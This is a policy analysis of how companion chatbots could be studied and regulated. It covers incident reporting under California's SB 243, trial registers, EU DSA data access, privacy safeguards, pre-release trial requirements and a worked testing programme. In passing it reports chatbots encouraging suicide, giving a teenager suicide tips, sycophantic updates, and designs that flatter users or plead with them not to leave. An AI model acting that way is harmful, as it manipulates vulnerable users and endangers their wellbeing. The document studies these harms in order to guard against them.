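California has the most specific reporting law for companion chatbots, SB 243. According to Digital Policy Alert, the governor signed it on October 13, 2025, it took effect on January 1, 2026, and the duty to report begins on July 1, 2027. Companies will then have to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The Daily Journal reports that companies must include their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The reports will contain no personal information about users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot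 Legislation*.

The number of referrals will be a poor measure of harm. A company could report more referrals because its users are in greater distress, because it has more users, or because its software recognises distress better. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't specify any, so figures from different companies may not be comparable. It also doesn't require companies to report delusions, hospital admissions or deaths.

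Other laws cover a broader range of subjects but leave out most individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, but neither has to combine or publish them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers. They require reports of catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a single user's psychosis would not qualify. The researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

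A law closer to pharmacovigilance rules would require companies to report each suspected serious harm they learn of, including the chatbot version and dates of use, and to publish each version's monthly number of users and hours of use. Researchers could then calculate the number of reports per million users for each version, but they would still need a controlled study to determine whether the version caused the harm.

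## Public registration of studies and outside access to company data

A controlled study can show whether a chatbot version harms people, but the result is of little use to others if the company doesn't share it. Outside researchers often can't repeat the work, because only the company knows who used which version and for how long. Public registration makes it harder to hide a study or change its aims afterwards. Access to company data lets outsiders check the company's findings and ask questions it did not.

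### What a registered plan fixes

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they see the data. It should state who can take part, how many people will take part, what each group will get, which outcome is the main one, when the study will end, and, in as much detail, how the researchers will calculate the result. A plan that said only "compare loneliness between the groups" would have let Fang and colleagues choose whether to adjust for daily minutes of use, a choice that probably explains why their first and revised findings differ. Researchers can still depart from a plan, and sometimes should, but readers can see that they did.

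In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, so reviewers can still ask for more participants or a better questionnaire. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. *Nature* accepted the 23-country trial of reduced social media use in this way. However, the review can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot. A journal could avoid this problem by approving a standard design, with fixed questionnaires and analysis, for researchers to apply to whichever version comes next.

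Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) compared large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and published before and after 2000, the year the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later ones (8%). Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so about half might have looked like successes if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since patients' ordinary care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add.

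*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. More than half of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them, but even among the original ones, only 50% supported their first hypothesis. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses. Even so, it is unlikely that 96% of psychologists' hypotheses are correct.

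### A register of company experiments

A detailed plan doesn't help if a company can run several trials and reveal only some of them. Suppose a new feature makes people 0.1 SD lonelier and the company runs ten trials with 392 people per group. Each trial has about a 29% chance of detecting the harm, so about three will find it. If the company publishes only the other seven, readers will see seven trials that found no statistically significant harm.

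Drug research has a well-documented example of selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the journal literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 to be so.

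Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. American law also requires most sponsors of drug and device trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted none for 36%.

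None of these rules covers an ordinary chatbot experiment. The American law applies only to products that the FDA regulates, and journals can't enforce their rules on a company that doesn't want to publish.

A register for chatbot companies should cover any test of memory, voice, personality or responses to distress that reaches more than, say, 1,000 users. Registering every experiment would be excessive, because large technology companies run thousands a year, many of them on details such as the colour of a button. But if companies had to register only the experiments that measure well-being, they could avoid registration by not measuring it. The register should also include pilots, since Meta describes Project Mercury as one and it would otherwise have been exempt.

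| What the company files | What this makes harder |
|---|---|
| Before the test: a serial number and start date | Concealing that the test took place |
| Before the test: the versions compared and exactly how they differ | Presenting a result for one version as evidence about another |
| Before the test: who is eligible and how many people are in each group | Leaving out vulnerable users after seeing their results |
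| Before the test: the main outcome, exact questions and largest acceptable harm | Switching to an outcome that looks better |
| Before the test: dates of planned checks and rules for stopping | Stopping as soon as the result looks good |
| Within a year of the end: results for every listed outcome, dropout and changes to the plan | Leaving an unfavourable result unpublished |

Companies will object that such entries would tell competitors what they are building. The register could keep a plan sealed until the product launches, for a year at most, and meanwhile publish only that a test exists and when its results are due. Alternatively, the company could keep the plan and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The hash would show that the plan hadn't changed, but a company could still file twenty plans and reveal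 only the one that turned out well, so the number of entries has to be public from the start.

Someone also has to look for unregistered experiments. The software that companies use to assign users to groups can keep a list of every experiment, and an auditor could compare that list with the register once a year.

### Questions that only company data can answer

Researchers don't need a company's help to ask people how lonely they are. But users often don't know which version of a chatbot they had on a given day, and they can't report their group in an A/B test if nobody told them about the test. They also rarely remember what the chatbot wrote.

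Even the amount of use is hard to learn from a survey. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, found a correlation of only 0.38 between the use that people reported and the use that devices recorded. If chatbot users are no more accurate and their errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38.

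Without accurate logs of chatbot use, a true correlation of 0.10 between use and later loneliness would appear as about 0.04. Researchers would need about 5,400 people to detect it, compared with about 780 if they had accurate logs.

### Partnerships, donated chats and secure facilities

Researchers can get chat logs most quickly by working with the company. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports two parallel studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One was the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues also describe. In the other, software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as affectionate language, and OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

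No outside team could have compared answers with real use on that scale. But because only OpenAI holds the conversations, other researchers can't repeat the analysis or check the software's labels against the conversations. The link between heavy use and dependence is also only a correlation.

Meta gave academics more control in its project on the 2020 American election, which produced the six-week deactivation trials. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. Meta's staff knew what data the company had, but the academics could not request data they didn't know about.

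Data that a company supplies can also be wrong. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. Another problem affected an experiment in Meta's election project that compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment, so the result might not hold for the feed people normally saw. A chatbot company could cause the same problem by changing the system prompt during a study, so it should provide a dated list of changes with the data.

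Users can also download their own chats and give researchers a copy. European data protection law gives users a right to their data, so the company can't veto the study. However, users who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. In the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, only 237, or 21%, shared their chat histories. If 5% of a chatbot's users confide in it about their marriage, and 10% of them donate their chats, compared with 50% of everyone else, only about 1% of donors will have confided in it about their marriage.

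Even a few donated chats can help check a company's data. If donors let researchers look them up in the company's file, any donor who is missing shows that the file is incomplete. When Facebook's data omitted half of its users, ten randomly chosen donors would almost certainly have exposed the problem, since the chance that all ten were in the file is 1 in 1,024. If a file omitted 5% of users, researchers would need 59 donors for a 95% chance of finding at least one who was missing.

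In a secure facility, researchers can analyse sensitive records but can't copy them, and staff check the results before releasing them. Statistical offices have long handled tax and health records this way. Under a partnership, the company decides which data go into the facility, but in the European Union a regulator can now decide.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 gives researchers a legal route to data from services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service's public pages. This helps researchers who study posts on X but is of little use for studying chatbots, because almost all conversations with them are private. Article 40(4) covers private data.

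To apply under Article 40(4), researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They don't have to be based in the EU, according to Bruns's conference report *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The research must help identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what a company is doing about them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include harm to minors, serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and negative effects on the right to private and family life. A study of whether a chatbot's memory feature isolates its users should therefore qualify.

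National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators handle the applications. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or the one in the country where the company has its EU base, but the latter makes the decision. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40 and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the time limits.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
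|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send the company a formal request for the data | Regulator in the company's country | 80 working days, longer if justified |
| Ask for a change to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the change | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Company and regulator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Mediator | 40 working days |

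Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the maximum wait for data at 175 working days. A researcher who applied in the first week of January 2027 might not see any data until September.

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* lists the only two grounds on which a company can ask for a change to a data request. Either the company doesn't have access to the data, or sharing them would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access. Under the regulation, commercial concerns can justify tighter conditions of access but not automatic refusal. Mediation isn't binding, and the regulator can decline to take part. But a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may be able to appeal in Ireland under broadcasting law, according to a legal briefing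 on Mondaq.

The regulation lists individual usage histories and pre-launch tests of new features, including A/B results, as examples of data that researchers can request. If the regulation had covered ChatGPT in 2025, researchers could have requested data from the test that OpenAI ran before its sycophantic update. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, which should help with the problem Wagner described. But in a keynote that Bruns reports, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and very superficial.

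So far, hardly anyone has obtained private data in this way. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet gained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Weller said that regulators had still approved none. But that month Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using Article 40(4) access to study Google's AI summaries. This conflicts with Weller's account, and AlgorithmWatch may only have had an application under way.

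*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's failed application for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. On February 19, the Irish regulator told the team that its application had failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of security and of independence from commercial interests, even though two members had taken part in an earlier trial run of the procedure. Some strictness is reasonable when the data are private, but few university departments can meet such requirements without specialist help. Researchers seeking public data also had problems in the first year of access. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, they met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

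### Whether ChatGPT's designation covers ordinary chat

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, which brings OpenAI under Article 40. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says the companies have four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, which matches the four-month period if OpenAI was notified on the day of the announcement. On either date, the new duties did not yet apply in early December.

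It is less clear whether researchers will be able to study ordinary chat. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI declared 159.1 million European users of ChatGPT's search function. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with her husband may never trigger a search, so OpenAI could argue that her conversation lies outside the designated service. The Commission's announcement doesn't settle the point, and Mast's *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) reports that the decision itself was still unpublished on September 2.

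Vermeulen and Lemoine see arguments on both sides of whether the EU rules that apply to ChatGPT's search engine also cover its chat. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which suggests that the rules can cover only part of a product. But OpenAI has to assess risks from its search engine and any "related systems", and chat may well be one. The second argument seems stronger, because users don't experience search and chat as separate products. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so a conversation can switch in and out of search within a few messages. A dataset limited to the messages that triggered a search would also be nearly useless for studying relationships.

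Even a broad reading would so far cover only ChatGPT, the first chatbot to be designated. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million European users would not be covered, although some of their users may be among the most attached. Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to be designated once they pass the threshold.

Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it for inadequate risk assessment in May 2026, according to PPC Land. If OpenAI refused a valid request in 2027 and the case took as long, the fine would come in 2029.

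### The United Kingdom and the United States

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom can demand data for its own use. In February 2026, it asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures that included how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Researchers have no equivalent power. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a right of access for research on online safety, but they must first make detailed regulations. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that without better access, nobody independent can check whether new protections for teenagers work. Voluntary access has proved unreliable. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed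 its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

The United States gives researchers no general right to company data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have let approved researchers request data from social media companies, but Congress did not pass it. Courts can force companies to hand over large amounts of data in lawsuits. In November 2025, a judge in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI ordered the company to provide 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs wanted evidence of copying, and the order gave researchers no right to use the conversations to study social effects such as loneliness.

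### The privacy of intimate conversations

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing their names doesn't make the conversations anonymous. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million web searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation contains far more clues than a list of searches. It may also describe a partner, child or friend, and the user's consent can't cover them.

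Researchers can answer many questions without reading any conversations. To compare two versions of a chatbot, they may need only the number of people in each group who show signs of severe distress. A company can protect even these counts with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results before anyone sees them. It guarantees that

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

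for every possible result and every user. With ε = 0.1, no result becomes more than about 10.5% more likely because any one person is in the data. For a simple count in which each person appears at most once, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 14. Suppose that software flags 1,500 people in one group of a million and 1,650 in the other. The noise hardly matters, because chance alone gives the first count a standard deviation of about 39. But if the counts were one suicide and three suicides, the noise would hide the difference completely.

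Counts also can't show whether a user or her chatbot first suggested that the chatbot was conscious, so someone has to read the messages. Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Digital Services Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that companies tend to interpret the word as aggregated, anonymous statistics. Under that interpretation, researchers could not study how a delusion develops in conversation.

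A reasonable compromise is to use counts wherever they are enough, and to read transcripts only in a secure facility, with the users' explicit consent if possible. The EU rules already provide for much of this. A regulator can require a secure environment in which each researcher has their own login, sees only the approved data and leaves a record of every access. Applicants must also assess the risks to people's privacy. For chatbots, regulators should also require software that removes names and places before anyone reads a transcript, and ban attempts to identify or contact the people in it. Users who consent will differ from those who don't, so researchers should compare the two groups using counts before drawing conclusions about all users.

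These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a leak could harm people who were already in distress. But the company stores the same conversations whether or not researchers see them, so letting ten vetted people read a few thousand transcripts under supervision adds little to the existing risk.

### Data that nobody collected

Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't oblige a company to collect new data. OpenAI doesn't have to choose at random who gets a new feature first, keep a holdout group, or ask users about their friendships before a launch. If researchers request loneliness scores that OpenAI never collected, the company can truthfully answer that it doesn't have them, which is one of the two permitted grounds for changing a request. The A/B results from April 2025, for example, would have contained nothing about users' relationships. A right of access could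 even discourage a company from asking awkward questions, because a company that measures less has less to hand over.

Researchers can fill part of this gap themselves. They could survey a panel of several thousand ChatGPT users every two months, whether or not a release was coming, and get their consent to link the answers to OpenAI's records. They would then use Article 40 to request data on which versions each person used, for how many hours, and when they got access to new features. The regulation supports combining company data with data from other sources. By the time OpenAI launched a feature, the panel would have answered the same questions several times. The nine-month wait for the company's records would delay the analysis without invalidating it.

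If OpenAI had assigned the feature at random for an A/B test, researchers could use the test as a randomised trial of the feature's effect on loneliness, even if the company ran it for other reasons. The trial might be small, though. If the test covered 1% of users, a panel of 5,000 would include only about 50 people with the new feature, and detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take a panel of roughly 80,000. If OpenAI instead gave the feature to paying customers first, or to everyone on the same day, access to the company's data would not give researchers a randomised comparison group.

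## Making release depend on study results

A government could make companies produce the missing evidence by forbidding release until they have shown certain results, as drug regulators do. In May 2026, Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, proposed such a rule for companion chatbots. New laws in California and China require companies to assess these chatbots before release, but neither requires a trial with people.

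### The phases of drug testing

A drug developer first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then gives the drug to successively larger groups of people, expanding only if the earlier results justify exposing more of them. The table shows typical group sizes in American trials. For a harm that nobody in a phase suffered, it also shows the upper limit on the harm's rate, calculated with the rule of three (or its exact version for the smallest groups).

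| Phase | People | Main purpose | Risk that could remain after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | 3% to 14% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose | About 1% with 300 people |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Measure the benefit and the commoner side effects | About 0.1% with 3,000 people |
| 4, after approval | Thousands or more | Find rare and delayed side effects | About 0.003% with 100,000 people |

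A drug that damages the liver of one patient in five will probably fail testing after a few dozen people have taken it. But this cautious process is slow, and Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts it at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices.

### Bernstein's proposal

In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), Bernstein describes three layers of harm from companion chatbots: missing guardrails, as when a chatbot encourages suicide; designs that foster dependence, such as flattery or pleading with users not to leave; and the loss of social skills, especially in children. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use. Bernstein would instead regulate software by its impact, so a product that affects health would need approval even if its maker sold it as entertainment. Before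 launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

Simulated users can test the guardrails. Studying excessive use requires real users and a measure of damage to daily life. Testing for displacement requires a randomised trial that records time spent with other people, and a regulator would have to set the margin. Bernstein does not specify the margin or the size and length of the studies, which would determine how strict the rule was. With a margin of 0.3 SD, a company could test a harmless chatbot on 174 people per group. Almost every average effect found so far in trials of chatbots and social media would be small enough to pass at that margin.

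Regulating by impact is also somewhat circular, because nobody knows a product's impact until someone has studied it. A regulator would need a trigger it can check in advance, such as the number of users or the addition of long-term memory.

Many companion chatbots are already on the market, so Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency would have the power to order a harmful product off the market until the company had made it safe. Carmakers already carry out some recalls by remote software update, and a chatbot company could switch off a feature the same way. Bernstein expects most recalls to be voluntary, as they are for cars and medical devices, because companies know the agency can force them. She would also require companies to report harms and changes in use. She answers the complaint that this is a burden by saying that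 companies already collect the data for advertising and training. They do collect data on hours of use, but not on loneliness or lost friendships.

Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors, such as the federal GUARD Act, are really recalls, since a company could redesign its product and return it to the market. The comparison is only partly convincing. A recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, while these bans cover a whole category. Returning to the market could also be very hard, because a company would have to let some children use its companion for years to show that it doesn't disrupt children's social development.

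### What medical-device law covers

The FDA already requires its permission for some therapy chatbots. On November 6, 2025, the agency's advisers met to discuss such products, and their chair said the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

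According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Its members wanted trials to measure symptoms, how well patients function in daily life, and how often the chatbot misses a crisis. They thought patients on waiting lists might not be ideal comparison groups. Before anyone sold such a chatbot without a prescription, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For patients aged 21 or under, they called for large trials run by specialists.

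Nothing comparable applies to a companion chatbot with millions of teenage users if its maker doesn't claim that it treats anything. Members of the public who spoke at the meeting disagreed about whether that should change. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that well-designed products of this kind carry little risk and that existing rules are enough.

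The current law gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims, since making them would require medical evidence. Woebot Health, which had run one of the more careful trials of a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Under Bernstein's rule, a competitor could no longer avoid those requirements by calling its chatbot a friend.

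### The laws of 2026

California's governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law is named after a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT, but OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). From July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version in the state, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The company must also summarise its evaluations and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

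Companies could probably meet this requirement by testing with simulated teenagers, because the law doesn't require a trial or specify a result that would block release. It requires tests with real children and parents only to check whether they can find and use the safety controls. The law covers psychological harm only if it is severe, which presumably excludes a slight rise in loneliness. Independent audits begin by 2029.

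The law treats long-term memory as a risk without requiring evidence of harm. Companies must turn it off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. In the steering-vector trial, memory had no effect on adults' psychological health over a month, but nobody has run such a trial with children.

China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, after a major technical change, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. The rules forbid providers to damage users' real relationships, but the assessment, which must cover subjects such as crisis procedures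 and hours of use, doesn't have to measure those relationships. Fines are capped at about $30,000, though the authorities can also shut a service down. Other American state laws passed in 2026 mostly require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

### Versions that change faster than trials finish

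The most serious practical objection to requiring trials before release is that chatbots change too quickly. If a company updates its chatbot every two months, the version tested in a three-month trial will be out of date before the trial ends. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible. A slower release schedule would help, although companies would still need to fix faults quickly. There are also ways to keep one trial's results useful for longer.

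Researchers can test features instead of versions. A company could assign 5,000 people to four equal groups that get memory, a warmer voice, both or neither. Comparing the 2,500 people who have a feature with the 2,500 who don't gives that feature's average effect, so one trial measures both features as precisely as it could measure one. The trial is less able to detect whether the features are worse together. It could reliably detect that memory does more harm with the warm voice than without it only if the difference were at least about 0.16 SD, twice the smallest effect it could detect for either feature alone. The result may also not carry over to a new model, because memory that is harmless in a chatbot that disagrees with its users could be harmful in one that flatters them.

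A bridging study can check whether the original findings carry over to a new model. Drug regulators use these studies when a company wants to sell a drug in a new region. A small trial tests whether the original results apply to patients there, so the company doesn't have to repeat the large trials. A chatbot company that moved its memory feature to a new model could compare the feature on the old and new models for two weeks, with 300 people per group, using measures that change quickly, such as attachment and daily use. If the results were close, the original findings would still apply. This works only if those measures predict harms that take longer to appear, which researchers have yet to show. The company should compare each new model with the one in the original trial, not the previous one.

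The FDA has a procedure for planned updates to medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new application. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, told the advisers that developers should do the continuous testing and the FDA should audit how they do it. This division of work is realistic, but the auditors would have to repeat some of the tests, or the company would again be judging its own product.

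In a platform trial, researchers add and drop treatments under one protocol, with a shared comparison group. British researchers began testing Covid-19 treatments this way in the RECOVERY trial in March 2020, and by June they had found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A standing trial of chatbots would already have its questionnaires, ethics approval and participants when a new version arrived. With 2,500 people per group, testing four versions takes 20,000 people in separate trials but 12,500 in one trial with a shared comparison group. If the comparison group happened to be unusually lonely during the trial, though, all four versions would look better than they were. Researchers should also compare each version only with people they assigned to the comparison group over the same period, because habits change.

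### Uses, placebos, delay and cost

A drug is approved for a particular disease and dose, but the same person may use ChatGPT for both a spreadsheet and advice about her divorce, for as long as she likes. A trial can accommodate this by giving people access and letting them use the chatbot as they choose, which measures the average effect of releasing it. But going by Pew's figures, a group of 2,500 users would include only about 200 who use chatbots for companionship. Among them, a trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.28 standard deviations or more, so researchers would have to recruit extra companion users to detect smaller effects. A regulator could also approve a product for adults while waiting for evidence about teenagers.

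Chatbots have no equivalent of a placebo pill, but they can be tested without one, as surgery and psychotherapy often are. The natural comparison for a new feature is the existing version, and participants may not know which they have. In Woebot's trial, participants did no better than chance at guessing which they had. Long-term memory is harder to hide, because people notice when a chatbot remembers their mother's name, so researchers should record participants' expectations at the start. A trial of an entirely new companion app would need two comparison groups, one given a plain chatbot and the other given no new chatbot.

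Delaying release does harm if the product is good. For example, the FDA's advisers thought a therapy chatbot could bring earlier help to people in rural areas. When California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025, he wrote that young people could not prepare for a world full of AI if the state kept the tools from them. Bernstein replies that without regulation "the entire population of users serves as the test population".

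How long it is worth waiting depends on the numbers. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of being harmful, and testing delays it by six months. Without the test, a harm would continue for three years before anyone acted on it, and the test catches 80% of harmful features. Ignoring false alarms, the delay is worthwhile if

0.1 × 0.8 × 36 × H > 0.9 × 6 × B,

where H is the monthly harm from a harmful feature and B is the monthly benefit from a harmless one. H then has to be at least 1.9 times B. That may well hold for a voice designed to make people feel attached. It probably doesn't for a button that connects users to a crisis line, which a company should be able to release at once.

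The cost of trials would fall hardest on small companies. Paying 5,000 participants $100 each comes to $500,000 before salaries, which OpenAI could easily afford but which could bankrupt a start-up. California exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032, though not from its risk assessments. Unfortunately, the exemption probably covers specialist companion apps such as Replika, which did much worse than ChatGPT and Claude in simulated crises. It would be better to base the requirements on the number of users, as China partly does, because the same risk harms far more people in a larger product. Small companies could also enter their products in a shared platform trial, with fees that depend on their number of users.

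Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies might cite an authorisation as a defence when injured people sue. Any law requiring approval should therefore state that approval is no defence, particularly since the trials behind it would miss most rare harms.

### A worked programme for memory and voice

The following programme is an illustration and doesn't come from any regulator or company. A company with 50 million adult users wants to add the warmer voice and long-term memory described at the beginning. The comparison group keeps the current version. "Board" means a group of independent clinicians and statisticians.

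| Stage | People | Duration | Rule for continuing | Who decides | What could still pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | None | 2 weeks | No dangerous reply in 3,000 crisis conversations | Company, after an outside laboratory confirms the result with its own scenarios | Any effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Small trial | 300 adults per group | 4 weeks | No significant rise in loneliness or fall in time with other people, and no serious event that clinicians attribute to the feature | Board | Average effects below about 0.23 SD; events rarer than 1 in 100 |
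| Large trial | 2,500 adults per group | 3 months | 95% confidence intervals rule out a harm of 0.1 SD on both outcomes | Regulator, advised by the board | Many effects below about 0.08 SD; events rarer than 1 in 800; slow harms |
| Random release | 500,000 adults per group | 6 months | No significant rise in hospital admissions for psychosis or self-harm at any planned check | Board can pause; regulator decides on full release | Rarer events; harms that take years; effects that need most people to be users |
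| Surveillance | All users, with 1% held out at random | As long as the feature exists | Yearly review of surveys, reports and health records | Regulator, which can order a recall | Gradual harms to non-users; harms that begin after the holdout ends |

Even a perfect result with simulated users would show only that the rate of dangerous replies in those scenarios is probably below 1 in 1,000. The small trial is meant to catch a big mistake before thousands of people are exposed. Adjusting for starting loneliness would let it detect a change of about 0.11 SD instead of 0.23 SD, if scores are as stable as in Fang and colleagues' trial.

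In the large trial, without that adjustment, the feature would pass only if its estimated harm were below about 0.045 SD. A harmless feature would pass on both outcomes at least 88% of the time. A feature that made everybody 0.05 SD lonelier would still pass the loneliness test about 42% of the time, and could leave the company with roughly 140,000 more very lonely users. If the same proportion of people dropped out as in Fang and colleagues' trial, the company would need to enrol about 13,000 to end up with 5,000.

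The random release is meant to detect rare events. Detecting a doubling in the rate of an event that affects 1 in 10,000 people takes about 235,000 people per group. If that is the yearly rate, only half the events will happen within six months, so the company needs about 470,000 people per group. With 500,000 per group, researchers would expect 25 admissions among people with the old version and 50 among those with the new one if the feature doubled the risk. Researchers can count admissions only among people who share their health records. If one in five agreed to do so, the chance of detecting the doubling would fall to about 25%. The company could invite five million people to compensate, but that is a tenth of its users, which is too many for a small release.

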